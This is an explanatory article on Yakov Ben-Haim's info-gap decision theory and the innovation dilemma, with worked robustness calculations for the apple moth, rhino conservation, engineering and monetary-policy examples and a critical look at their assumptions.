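# The innovation dilemma in info-gap decision theory: choosing between a promising new option and a familiar one

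## The dilemma and how info-gap theory measures robustness

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options under severe uncertainty, when nobody knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa, developed it. One problem he applies it to is what he calls the innovation dilemma, the choice between a new option that looks better on the best estimates but is more uncertain, and a familiar option that looks worse but is better understood. The theory ranks the two by how wrong the estimates can be before each option fails to deliver an acceptable outcome. This ranking can differ from one based on the estimates alone.

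In *Dilemmas of the Age of Innovation* (2018), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, Ben-Haim gives the everyday example of choosing between a tablet and a printed book for teaching young children to read. A tablet can speak, show films and link to a vast amount of material, so it looks like the better tool. But reading on a tablet differs from reading print in ways that may do harm nobody has yet had time to observe. The dilemma will disappear once people know as much about reading on tablets as they now know about reading on paper, but the teacher has to choose before then.

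The innovation dilemma differs from ordinary risk-taking. A roulette player may lose, but can calculate the chance of losing and decide whether the bet is worth it. Ben-Haim (2016) recounts in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* that in 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases with known probability distributions and "true uncertainty" for the rest. The teacher faces true uncertainty, because the tablet has no long record from which to estimate how often it fails.

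More data would not always help. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim borrows an argument from the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper. People's knowledge affects their behaviour, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, so past behaviour cannot fully determine future behaviour. Even a careful probability model may therefore miss the changes that matter most.

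The same paper defines the dilemma by three features: the decision maker has needs that must be met, present practice may or may not meet them, and the innovation promises a marked improvement but is far more uncertain. Ben-Haim then considers two easy cases. If the present situation is plainly unacceptable, change is the right choice, and if it is perfectly satisfactory, there is no reason to change. The right choice therefore depends on what the decision maker needs, and no general maxim such as "always try to improve" can settle it.

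### From engineering to a general theory

The theory came out of engineering. Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* describes four stages: the assay of material (measuring the amount of a substance), mechanical systems, mechanical reliability, and decisions in general. Ben-Haim's list of his books follows roughly the same path, from a 1985 volume on assaying spatially random material, through a 1990 book with Isaac Elishakoff on applied mechanics, to *Robust Reliability in the Mechanical Sciences* in 1996.

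Reliability engineers traditionally asked how likely a machine was to complete its task. But according to Technion's *Mechanical Reliability*, much of the uncertainty in a machine comes from unfamiliar environments, new materials and new uses of existing technology. An engineer can write down a probability distribution for these, but checking it may be hard. In his 1996 book, Ben-Haim asked instead how wrong the models and data can be before the design stops meeting its specification. Answering that question doesn't require a probability distribution.

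In *Information Gap Decision Theory*, Ben-Haim (2001) extended that question from machines to economics, medicine, environmental management and other fields. He defined an info-gap as the disparity between what is known and what needs to be known to make a well-founded decision, so the term covers only ignorance that bears on the decision at hand. The second edition, *Info-Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2006), added examples from biological conservation and preparedness against terrorism, along with a theorem on when the robust choice is also the one more likely to succeed.

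Ben-Haim's *The Dilemmas of Wonderland* (2018) is a book about the innovation dilemma for general readers. It criticises outcome optimisation, the practice of choosing whichever option has the best predicted outcome, or in the publisher's summary, "more is better, so most is best". Ben-Haim regards this as often irresponsible under the uncertainties of innovation. An optimiser exploits everything in a model, including its errors. *Dilemmas of robustness, opportuneness and informativeness* (Ben-Haim, 2026) applies info-gap theory to intelligence analysis, where a more informative assertion tends to be less reliable.

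### Three components

An info-gap analysis needs a system model, an uncertainty model and a performance requirement, as Ben-Haim explains in *Managing innovation dilemmas*. The system model connects an option and the uncertain facts to an outcome. Here the outcome is a loss, such as cost or damage, so smaller is better. The performance requirement is the critical loss, Lc, the largest loss the decision maker will accept.

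The uncertainty model starts with a best estimate of the uncertain quantity, based on current models and data, and surrounds it with a family of sets, U(h). The number h, called the horizon of uncertainty, is how far the true value may be from the best estimate, measured in stated units of error. For example, if an option has an estimated loss of 10 and the error unit is 2, U(h) contains every loss from 10 − 2h to 10 + 2h. The set runs from 8 to 12 at h = 1 and from 6 to 14 at h = 2.

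All info-gap models share two properties:

- Nesting: if h is smaller than h′, then U(h) lies inside U(h′). A wider horizon adds possibilities and never removes any.
- Contraction: U(0) contains the best estimate and nothing else.

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, points out that such a model has two levels of uncertainty. The analyst does not know which member of the set at a given h is the true one, and does not know h either. The error unit of 2 in the example is only a scale for measuring mistakes, so the loss could fall outside the range of 8 to 12.

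This is why Ben-Haim says there is no known worst case. Each set in the example has a worst member (at h = 2 it is a loss of 14), but the analyst has no grounds for stopping at h = 2 or any other horizon. Sometimes the possible error has no limit, and sometimes nobody can locate the limit. Ben-Haim's 2012 paper gives the example of long-range climate models, where scientific disputes may rule out any confident bound on the errors. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* points out that analysts who can barely describe a typical scenario can hardly be expected to describe the worst one. Critics dispute how far this separates info-gap theory from older worst-case methods.

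### The robustness function

The robustness of an option, written ĥ, is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which the loss stays within Lc wherever in U(h) the truth lies. In symbols, with L(u) for the loss when the uncertain quantity takes the value u:

ĥ(Lc) = max { h ≥ 0 : [ max of L(u) over all u in U(h) ] ≤ Lc }

The inner maximum is the greatest loss at a given horizon, and the outer maximum is the largest horizon at which that loss is acceptable. Ben-Haim's lecture notes give this form for problems where smaller values are better, and *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds (2011)* uses the same h and Lc.

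For the option with an estimated loss of 10 and an error unit of 2, the greatest loss at horizon h is 10 + 2h. Suppose the decision maker will accept a loss of up to 14. Then 10 + 2h must be no more than 14, so h can be at most 2, and ĥ(14) = 2. The estimate can be wrong by two error units, in the bad direction, before the option may fail. For any critical loss of 10 or more, the same steps give

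ĥ(Lc) = (Lc − 10) / 2

A stricter limit of 12 leaves a robustness of 1, and a looser limit of 16 raises it to 3.

The rise illustrates the trade-off between robustness and performance, which holds for every info-gap model. Any horizon that keeps the loss within 12 also keeps it within 14, so the largest horizon for 14 cannot be smaller than the largest for 12. Robustness therefore never falls as the requirement loosens. Ben-Haim's notes mention a nickname for this, the pessimist's theorem, because a stricter requirement leaves less room for error. The slope of the robustness curve shows how much more loss one must accept to gain robustness. In the example, each additional unit of robustness requires accepting 2 more units of loss, and an option with a larger error unit would require accepting more.

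Suppose the critical loss is exactly 10, the estimated loss. At h = 0 the only possibility is the best estimate, so the requirement holds. At any larger horizon, the set includes losses above 10, so ĥ(10) = 0. An option therefore has zero robustness for achieving exactly its estimated outcome, a property Ben-Haim calls zeroing. For a critical loss below 10, no horizon meets the requirement, and the lecture notes set the robustness to zero by convention. The argument assumes that the loss could be worse than estimated. If 10 were the largest possible loss, the robustness would not be zero, but we can rarely be sure of that with a new technology.

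The lecture notes give the example of a beam supported at each end, under a load that the engineer knows only roughly. The beam fails if the bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends it, exceeds a critical value. For a 4-metre beam with an estimated load of 1,000 newtons per metre along its whole length, Ben-Haim's formula gives an estimated bending moment of 2,000 newton-metres. If the beam can bear 3,000 newton-metres, its robustness is 500 newtons per metre, because the load can exceed the estimate by that much at every point without breaking the beam. If it can bear only 2,000, its robustness is zero.

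Robustness also depends on what the engineer knows about the errors. Suppose they are largest at the middle of the beam and decrease towards the supports in the shape of half a sine wave. The same beam under the same estimated load then tolerates an error of about 617 newtons per metre at its midpoint. Knowing the shape of the error increases the robustness, even though the engineer still does not know its size. Values of ĥ can be compared between two options only if the horizon of uncertainty means the same thing for both. A robustness of 500 newtons per metre, for instance, has no common scale with a robustness of two error units.

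### Why estimates make a poor ranking

Ben-Haim concludes from zeroing that predicted outcomes are a poor basis for choosing between designs, because the predictions have no robustness to errors in the models that produced them. Zeroing alone does not justify this conclusion, because it applies to every option, including the familiar one, and so cannot count against any one of them. If two options have the same error unit, the one with the lower estimated loss is also more robust at every critical loss where either has any robustness, so ranking them by estimated loss does no harm.

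Robustness depends on both the estimated loss and how fast the greatest possible loss grows as the horizon of uncertainty widens. Ranking options by their estimated losses ignores this rate of growth, which is likely to be high for a new option simply because it is new. The robustness curves of a new and a familiar option can therefore cross, in which case the better choice depends on the critical loss.

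When the models are reliable, an analyst can exploit them fully and get good results, and Ben-Haim says that in this case "you don't need info-gap theory". He describes it as a theory "for the epistemically impoverished". The analyst has to judge beforehand whether the models are reliable enough, since the robustness function does not determine this.

### Satisficing

Robust satisficing is Ben-Haim's term for choosing the option with the greatest robustness for a required outcome, instead of the option with the best estimated outcome. The word "satisficing" comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon, whose 1956 article *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* Ben-Haim cites. To satisfice is to look for an outcome that meets a requirement, not necessarily the best one. In 1955, Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory,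 who knows nearly everything relevant and can calculate which action ranks highest. Simon thought real people could not do this. According to The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics' *Herbert Alexander Simon*, he argued that information is costly and that nobody can know the consequences of many decisions anyway.

Simon used satisficing mainly to describe how people behave. Ben-Haim recommends it, even to someone who could calculate without limit, because perfect calculations with a wrong model still give a wrong answer. He also thinks that people who talk about maximising often want something more modest. A stockbroker may promise to maximise a client's wealth, but at the end of the year the broker boasts about having beaten other brokers. The owner of a firm who wants it to last as long as possible might be content with confidence that it will last another 40 years.

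A satisficer can have high standards, since the critical loss can be as strict as the situation requires. Robust satisficing also still involves optimisation. In another 2012 paper, *Doing Our Best* (abstract in Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*), Ben-Haim argues that people should optimise robustness rather than performance under uncertainty. The decision maker still has to supply the critical loss, and two people with different needs can rank the same options differently without either making a mistake. Ben-Haim accepts this. He writes in his lecture notes that the theory does not determine a unique "rational decision", and in *Info-Gap Theory*, a talk at the University of Denver, Ben-Haim (2025) called the resolution of an innovation dilemma "never unambiguous".

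## When robustness curves cross and the preference reverses

In 2007 the light brown apple moth, an Australian species that feeds on many fruit and garden plants, was found in California. Federal and state officials began an eradication programme that included spraying mating-disruption pheromones from aircraft. Several University of California entomologists objected that the moth had been there for decades, could not be eradicated and was not damaging crops. A state court suspended the spraying in 2008, and in March 2010 the US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service gave up eradication in favour of containment, as its *Response to Petitions for the Reclassification of Light Brown Apple Moth* (2014) recounts.

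Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt (2013) use the controversy as a worked example in *Policy Dilemma of Innovation* and sort the experts into three groups. Pessimists expect the moth to cost $1.1 billion a year and think no programme can reduce that. Activists think a programme costing $0.09 billion would hold the loss to $0.55 billion. Optimists think the moth is harmless. In the first version of the analysis, Ben-Haim and his colleagues leave out the optimists as a precaution and compare doing nothing with attempting eradication.

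Eradication is the new option. It is expected to halve the loss, but it may fail, and it may also cause other harm, such as trade sanctions or damage to people's health. The total loss could then exceed even the pessimists' figure. Doing nothing has a bad but more predictable outcome, so its error unit is smaller. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Programme cost | Estimated loss from the moth | Estimated total loss | Error unit |
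|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Intervene | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

### Finding the crossing

The robustness formula has the same form as in the earlier example, with the programme cost now included in the estimated loss:

ĥ(Lc) = (Lc − estimated total loss) / error unit

For the two policies:

- Do nothing: ĥ = (Lc − 1.1) / 0.2
- Intervene: ĥ = (Lc − 0.64) / 0.55

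Both curves are straight lines. The line for intervening leaves the axis first, at a critical loss of 0.64, but it is less steep. Each additional unit of robustness requires accepting another $0.55 billion of loss under intervention, and only $0.2 billion under doing nothing. The second line therefore catches up with the first. They meet where

(Lc − 1.1) / 0.2 = (Lc − 0.64) / 0.55

Multiplying out leaves 0.35 Lc = 0.477, so the curves cross at a critical loss of about $1.36 billion, where both policies have a robustness of about 1.31. Ben-Haim and colleagues give the crossing as about $1.4 billion.

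| Critical loss | ĥ, intervene | ĥ, do nothing | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 0.5 | intervene |
| 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.31 | equal |
| 2 | 2.47 | 4.5 | do nothing |
| 3 | 4.29 | 9.5 | do nothing |

On this criterion, a policy maker who can accept a loss of at most $1.2 billion should intervene, and one who can accept a loss of $2 billion should do nothing. The best estimates favour intervention in both cases. When the more robust option changes with the required outcome, Ben-Haim calls it a preference reversal, after a related phenomenon in psychology.

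At a critical loss of $1.1 billion, the paper puts the robustness of intervention at 1, but its own formula gives 0.84 when the loss includes the programme cost. Intervention ranks higher either way, since doing nothing has zero robustness at that critical loss.

The same steps work for any two options with straight robustness curves. If the new option has estimated total loss L₁ and error unit s₁, and the familiar one has L₂ and s₂, the curves cross at

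ĥ = (L₂ − L₁) / (s₁ − s₂)

and the critical loss at that point is L₂ + s₂ĥ. For the moth, this is 0.46 / 0.35, or 1.31, and 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.31, or 1.36. The crossing has positive robustness when the new option has both the lower estimate and the larger error unit, which is what makes the choice an innovation dilemma in the first place.

In this formula, a larger promised improvement moves the crossing up, so the new option is more robust over a wider range of requirements. More uncertainty about the new option moves the crossing down. For example, if the error unit for intervention were 1.1 instead of 0.55, the curves would cross at about $1.2 billion. The formula doesn't apply when robustness curves bend, but Ben-Haim explains crossings in general in the same way.

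### What loss is acceptable, and how much robustness is enough

Ben-Haim and colleagues suggest that a public agency or the legislature might set the critical loss. They also let the policy maker revise it. A policy maker who at first refuses any loss above $0.2 billion will find that no available policy keeps the loss close to that, and may then accept a larger one.

The policy maker must also judge whether the more robust policy is robust enough. At a critical loss of $1.2 billion, intervention is twice as robust as doing nothing, but its robustness is still only about 1. If the loss exceeds the estimate by much more than one error unit, because eradication fails or does collateral damage, the policy maker misses the target. The policy maker may well find such an error credible without being able to say how probable it is. Neither policy can then be relied on to keep the loss to $1.2 billion,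 so intervention's greater robustness matters little.

If the policy maker wants a robustness of 3, doing nothing provides it at a critical loss of $1.7 billion, while intervention provides it only at $2.29 billion. For a robustness of 5, the figures are $2.1 billion and $3.39 billion. Doing nothing is preferable for any robustness above 1.31, where the curves cross, because it offers the same robustness for a smaller accepted loss. A policy maker who started with a strict limit on losses and preferred intervention can therefore end up preferring to do nothing, without changing any estimates.

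This argument assumes that the policy maker can tolerate the larger loss. If any loss above $1.2 billion would be ruinous, intervention's low robustness is no reason to switch to doing nothing, because doing nothing is even less robust for that requirement. The policy maker would do better to look for a third policy or, if there is none, to intervene and prepare for the worst.

How much robustness is enough? Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Value Judgements*, says there is no absolute scale. He points out that users of probability have the same problem, since they also have to decide how high a probability of success is high enough. He offers three ways of judging, all of them arguments by analogy:

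- Compare the option with a similar system that has performed well, and see whether its robustness is close to that system's.
- Divide the tolerable error by the estimate, to see whether it is large relative to the quantity in question.
- Start from a difference in outcomes that people already regard as large, and treat the corresponding difference in robustness as large too.

The last of these is easy to apply to the moth example. If the policy maker regards the difference between losing $1.2 billion and losing $1.7 billion as large, then the corresponding rise in the robustness of doing nothing, from 0.5 to 3, is also large. But the same $0.5 billion difference raises the robustness of intervention by only 0.9, so by the same reasoning 0.9 would also be a large increase. Ben-Haim describes such analogies as plausible inference, not proof, and this one seems too loose to settle a close case.

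### Two periods

Ben-Haim and colleagues next consider two periods, with the option of intervening in either, both or neither. A discount factor of 0.7 makes a dollar lost in the second period count as 70 cents. The estimated totals below are the paper's, and the other figures come from applying its formula.

| Policy | Estimated total loss | Error unit | ĥ at Lc = 2 | ĥ at Lc = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
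| Intervene in both periods | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 2.04 |
| Intervene in the first only | 1.41 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 2.30 |
| Intervene in the second only | 1.55 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 2.48 |
| Never intervene | 1.87 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 3.32 |

Up to a critical loss of about $2.3 billion, the four policies rank in the same order by robustness as by best estimates. Above that loss, the order is fully reversed. All four curves cross at one point because each period repeats the one-period comparison. At a horizon of 1.31, the greatest loss in a period is $1.36 billion whether or not the policy maker intervenes, so it makes no difference in which periods the policy maker does so.

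The paper then treats the discount factor as uncertain too. People discount future losses partly because they expect someone to find a solution by then, and nobody can know how fast solutions will arrive. The added uncertainty lowers the robustness of every policy somewhat. According to the paper's formula, it also moves the crossing from $2.3 billion to about $2.7 billion, because at that horizon of uncertainty the second period's losses may not be discounted at all.

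### Weighing the experts

The analysis so far has not used the optimists' estimates. In the last version, the policy maker weights each group of experts by how credible they seem and uses the weighted average of their loss figures. With weights of 0.2 for the optimists and 0.4 each for the activists and pessimists, the two-period curves still cross, near $2.2 billion. With 0.7 for the optimists and 0.15 for each of the others, the curves no longer cross, and the policy of never intervening is the most robust throughout.

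The crossing disappears because intervention no longer has the lower estimated loss. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how much harm the moth does, but they agree that a programme would not change it. Only the activists expect the programme to save anything, and they put the saving at $0.55 billion. At a weight of 0.15, that adds $0.0825 billion to the average saving, which is less than the programme's cost of $0.09 billion. Intervention then has both the higher estimated loss and the larger error unit. On these figures, the dilemma exists only if the policy maker gives the activists a weight above about 0.16.

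Giving the optimists more weight also makes a given requirement easier to meet. At a critical loss of $1.5 billion, the policies tolerate between 1.5 and 2 units of error when the optimists have most of the weight, and almost none with the earlier weights.

This version allows for errors in each group's loss figures but takes the weights as given. That is a significant gap, since the weights determine whether the curves cross at all. A policy maker undecided between the two sets of weights would have to run the analysis with both, as the paper does, and would get different advice from each when the requirements are strict.

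### How far the result depends on the error units

The reversal depends on the claim that the outcome of doing nothing is much better known than the outcome of intervening. Ben-Haim and colleagues state the two error units without deriving them. They say such a unit may come from the variability of historical data or from expert judgement, and that without either, the analyst can measure the error as a fraction of the estimate.

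They do not try this fallback on the moth, but their formula makes it easy to do. The error unit for doing nothing becomes 1.1, while the unit for intervening stays at 0.55 because it already equalled the estimate. At a critical loss of $2 billion, the robustness of intervention is still 2.47, while that of doing nothing falls from 4.5 to 0.82. Intervention now has both the lower estimate and the smaller unit, so the curves never cross and intervention is more robust for every critical loss above $0.64 billion. The preference reversal disappears even though the loss estimates and the programme cost are unchanged.

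But the fallback suits innovation dilemmas poorly. It treats an option with a large estimated loss as more uncertain simply because the loss is large, no matter how well people understand the option. In a choice like this one, where the familiar option has no programme cost, the option with the better estimate would always be more robust, so the analysis would only repeat the ranking by best estimates. An analyst who wants to represent the old option's greater familiarity has to get the error units from another source.

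Smaller changes also move the crossing. If the error unit for doing nothing were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the crossing would move from $1.36 billion to $1.65 billion, and at 0.4 it would move to $2.33 billion. There is some reason to think 0.2 is too small. The paper reports a Department of Agriculture estimate that an uncontrolled moth would cause annual production losses of between $694 million and $1.597 billion nationwide. Using half the width of that range, about $0.45 billion, as the error unit would put the crossing at about $3.2 billion, and intervention would be more robust for any stricter requirement.

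Outside reviewers also doubted how well officials understood the likely damage. The National Research Council's *Review of the U.S. Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection* (2009) found that APHIS had the authority to regulate the moth, but that its draft response to critics did not adequately explain how much economic harm the moth could cause.

APHIS (2021) lifted the quarantine, citing "the absence of significant damage in commercial agriculture". If the loss from doing nothing would have been close to zero, the $1.1 billion estimate was wrong by about 5.5 times its error unit of $0.2 billion. This is not a clean test, because government controls on the moth ran for years. But APHIS also found that growers' routine measures against other pests worked against this one, and those would have continued without any programme. Because the estimate was too high, doing nothing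 would have met the requirement anyway. The error still suggests that the supposedly better-known outcome was much less certain than the $0.2 billion figure implied.

The comparison also requires the horizon to mean the same thing for both policies. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) object to measures of this kind partly because such measures assume that uncertainty increases at the same rate for all uncertain factors. In the moth case, this assumption is in the ratio between the error units, which treats $0.2 billion of error about doing nothing as equivalent to $0.55 billion about intervening. Anyone who disputes that ratio can dispute the reversal, so it would be sensible to report the crossing for several ratios.

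### Opportuneness

Robustness counts only losses larger than expected. A wide error unit therefore lowers an option's robustness, even though a very uncertain option might also turn out much better than its estimate. Info-gap theory has a second measure for this possibility, called opportuneness. It is the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which a specified better-than-expected outcome, which Ben-Haim calls a windfall, becomes possible. A smaller value is better because it means the windfall is possible even if the estimate is only slightly wrong.

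At horizon h, the smallest total loss in the moth case is the estimated total minus h times the error unit. Setting this equal to the windfall loss and solving for h gives

opportuneness = (estimated total loss − windfall loss) / error unit

A windfall loss of $0.4 billion is well below both estimates. For this loss, intervention has an opportuneness of (0.64 − 0.4) / 0.55, or 0.44, and doing nothing has (1.1 − 0.4) / 0.2, or 3.5. Intervention could therefore produce the windfall if its estimate were wrong by less than half an error unit, while doing nothing would need an error of 3.5 units. Neither option guarantees the windfall, because opportuneness concerns what is possible, while robustness concerns what is certain within a given horizon.

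Ben-Haim and colleagues leave opportuneness out of their analysis and suggest that an agency that aims to prevent bad outcomes might reasonably do the same. Elsewhere, Ben-Haim says that opportuneness can break a tie between options of similar robustness. It would favour intervention for a critical loss near $1.36 billion, where the two policies are equally robust.

Robustness and opportuneness can also conflict. At a critical loss of $2 billion, doing nothing is the more robust policy, with a robustness of 4.5 against 2.47, while intervention is far more opportune for a loss of $0.4 billion. Ben-Haim notes that adjusting a decision slightly around its most robust setting can sometimes gain a lot of opportuneness for a small loss of robustness. The one-period moth case has no intermediate setting, so the policy maker has to decide whether protection against a loss above $2 billion matters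 more than the chance of keeping the loss to $0.4 billion.

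## Applications in engineering, conservation and public policy

### Polishing a drilled hole

A hole in a metal plate concentrates stress at its edge. The stress concentration factor is the ratio of the highest stress on that edge to the stress far from the hole, and engineers want to keep it low. In an example Ben-Haim published in 2016, a load pulls the plate equally in every direction, and the engineer must decide whether to polish the hole after drilling it.

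The best estimate of the unpolished hole's shape is a perfect circle, which gives a factor of 2.0. Polishing smooths the edge but leaves the hole slightly out of round, which raises the estimated factor to 2.9.

The uncertainty model describes the edge as a circle with waves added to it. The waves repeat up to 20 times around the edge of the polished hole and up to 100 times around the unpolished one, because drilling can leave small, sharp blemishes. The model also allows larger errors in each wave for the unpolished hole. The horizon h limits the combined size of the errors. Sharp blemishes can concentrate stress strongly, so the greatest possible stress concentration factor grows faster with h for the unpolished hole.

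The factor must stay within Lc everywhere on the edge. The robustness curves cross at about 3.3, so Ben-Haim advises leaving the hole unpolished if the factor must be below 3.3 and polishing it if a higher factor is acceptable. At a critical factor of 2.5, for instance, the polished hole has no robustness because its estimated factor already exceeds the limit, so the engineer can only leave the hole as drilled and hope that the blemishes are small.

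The unpolished hole looks better because its estimate leaves out the blemishes. Nobody knows where they will be, so the best estimate of each wave is zero. But under this load, a small wave in the edge raises the stress at some points and lowers it at others, and the requirement concerns the highest stress. A perfect circle therefore does better than any slightly wavy one. Almost all real drilled holes will have factors above 2.0, so 2.0 is closer to a best case than to a typical result. If an engineer estimated the factor from a batch of real holes, the unpolished hole might look worse from the start, and there would be no dilemma.

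Ben-Haim calls the choice an innovation dilemma, although leaving out a finishing step is not much of an innovation. A workshop that drills holes every day could also measure a sample and work out how often the factor exceeds 3.3, which would turn the uncertainty into ordinary risk. As in the moth case, the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error, which can be because an option is rough as well as because it is new. Ben-Haim (2008) proves in *Info-Gap Economics* that this combination is the general condition for a crossing in linear models with symmetric errors.

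### The Sumatran rhino

By the mid-1980s the Sumatran rhino survived only in a few small populations. In 1987 Maguire, Seal and Brussard compared ways to save it using expected utility, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Captive breeding ranked highest. In *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) re-examined the choice using a simplified set of options and illustrative figures.

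Regan and colleagues consider four possible causes of decline and assume that only one is at work. The table shows the estimated chance that the population dies out within 30 years, whereas they give the chance that it survives. "Demographic accidents" are chance events, such as a run of deaths, that can wipe out a small population.

| Cause of decline | Probability of the cause | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
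|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Expected chance of extinction | | 0.905 | 0.86 | 0.805 |

Captive breeding has the lowest expected chance of extinction, but nearly half of its estimated chance of success comes from the scenario in which poaching is the cause, which has a probability of only 0.1. It does worst against demographic accidents, the most likely cause.

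In the uncertainty model, every probability and every chance of survival may be wrong by up to a fraction h of its estimate. At h = 0.2, for example, the probability of demographic accidents may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, as long as the four probabilities still add up to 1. The worst case at a given horizon is that all the chances of survival fall by the fraction h and that demographic accidents become more likely by the same fraction, while the other causes become less likely. The greatest expected chance of extinction is then

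- Captive breeding: 1 − (1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h)
- New reserve: 1 − (1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h)

These are equal at a horizon of about 0.41, where both give a chance of extinction of about 0.93. Regan and colleagues report a horizon of about 0.15, but their table and uncertainty model give 0.41.

They recommend captive breeding to a manager who can accept a chance of extinction of at most 0.88, but warn that its robustness is low. They recommend the new reserve to a manager who can accept 0.93. If the chance of extinction has to be below 0.8, no option qualifies, and the manager must either accept a higher risk or look for other measures. On the corrected figures, the advice at 0.88 still holds, because captive breeding has a robustness of 0.22 and the reserve has 0.11. At 0.93 the two options are almost equally robust. The reserve is clearly more robust only for a manager who can accept a chance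 of extinction above 0.93.

The reversal also depends on how the analyst scales the errors. Regan and colleagues measure them as fractions of the chance of survival. With captive breeding, the rhinos' estimated chance of survival against poaching is 0.9, so an error of 20 percent could lower it to 0.72. If the analyst instead takes 20 percent of the chance of extinction, which is 0.1, survival could fall only to 0.88. If the analyst repeats the whole calculation with errors scaled this way, captive breeding is the most robust option for every requirement that any of the three can meet, and the curves never cross. Neither scale is more natural for rhinos, and neither represents how well conservationists understand each option, so the example isn't really about familiarity.

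### Interest rates in the euro area

Many economists describe central bank policy with a Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate according to how far inflation and output are from their desired levels. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, economists debated whether monetary policy should also take account of financial stability. Ben-Haim, Demertzis and Van den End (2017) studied this question for the euro area in *Fundamental uncertainty and unconventional monetary policy*, using four models, which they call rules. They estimated each one from quarterly data for 1990 to 2015.

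| Model | Interest rate responds to financial stress | Debt affects demand | Uncertain coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (Rule 0) | no | no | 2 |
| Stress (Rule 1) | yes | no | 2 |
| Debt (Rule 2) | no | yes | 3 |
| Full (Rule 3) | yes | yes | 3 |

The loss is the square of the inflation gap plus half the square of the output gap, and it must not exceed Lc in a chosen future quarter. The analysis treats the coefficients with the largest standard errors as uncertain. The unit of h is the standard error, a measure of how imprecise an estimate is. This scale is firmer than the assumed error units in the apple moth case, although standard errors reflect only the kinds of error found in past data.

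In the first quarter, the debt model has the lowest estimated loss, but the basic model is more robust for looser requirements, so their robustness curves cross. Ben-Haim presents this crossing as an innovation dilemma in *The Innovation Dilemma*, a lecture on economic policy. In the second quarter, the basic model is the most robust for every requirement. The debt model still has a lower estimated loss than the stress and full models, but both are more robust than the debt model once the critical loss exceeds about 1.6.

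The same robustness also requires accepting larger losses further into the future. With the full model, a robustness of 3 requires accepting a loss of 7.2 in the fourth quarter, 16.9 in the fifth and 164 in the eighth. Ben-Haim and his co-authors conclude that the model's predictions are of little use beyond about a year.

They recommend keeping price stability as the main objective. The central bank could also respond to financial stress, since this reduces robustness only slightly, but it should leave debt to macroprudential policy, the regulation that protects the financial system as a whole.

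The advice about debt is the weakest part of the study. The basic and debt models use the same form of Taylor rule and differ in whether debt affects demand, which a central bank can't choose. The basic model has fewer uncertain coefficients partly because it leaves debt out, but if debt affects demand, it does so whichever model the bank uses. Ben-Haim acknowledges part of the problem in his lecture, describing the basic model as "Less true; less vulnerable to error." A better comparison would test each interest-rate policy in the same range of possible economies, including those in which debt affects demand.

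Two later studies of the natural rate of interest, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, show how unstable such advice can be. Economists cannot observe this rate directly. In *Fundamental uncertainty about the natural rate of interest*, Ben-Haim and van den End (2019) found that responding to deviations from the policy targets was more robust. In a later version, *Assessing uncertainty in the natural rate of interest* (2022), they found a patient strategy more robust than an estimated Taylor rule, and an actively responsive strategy the least robust. Both versions apply info-gap theory to a small model of the euro area, so the advice seems to depend heavily on modelling choices.

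### Two methods on climate policy

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) applied both info-gap analysis and robust decision making to the same choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths. Robust decision making, which Lempert helped to develop, simulates candidate strategies in many possible futures and looks for the conditions in which each performs badly. Info-gap analysis, by contrast, has to start from a best estimate.

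The study used a modified version of DICE, a model that links the world economy to the climate. In this version, exceeding an unknown threshold of carbon dioxide may cause a costly collapse of North Atlantic circulation. The draft compared four strategies in 2,662 possible futures.

Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". They also found that the methods differ in the order of their steps, their treatment of gains and losses, and their use of imprecise information about probabilities. The broad agreement is mildly reassuring about the choice of method, but it is little evidence that the advice was right, because a mistake in the climate model could distort the results of both.

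The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, reviewed the draft in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) and complained that it does not specify the function that turns a strategy and a future into an outcome, so nobody can check the results. Four strategies and 2,662 futures give only 10,648 outcomes, which would fit in a spreadsheet. With so few futures, it seems fair to ask, as Sniedovich does, why the study didn't examine each strategy in every future instead of measuring robustness around an estimate.

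The draft also states that neither method strictly ranks the options, and Sniedovich replies that info-gap theory does rank them. Both are partly right, because the theory ranks the options once someone has set the critical loss, but until then it only shows how the ranking changes with that loss.

### New options, and single plans

Few of these applications compare something new with something established. In one clear case, from Ben-Haim's lecture, poor farmers must decide whether to replace their traditional methods with new crop strains, irrigation and machinery. They need 1,171 kilograms of wheat per hectare to survive. With traditional methods, the harvest falls short one year in 20, a figure Ben-Haim treats as known. With the new methods, the estimate is one year in 303, but it is least reliable for rare, very bad harvests.

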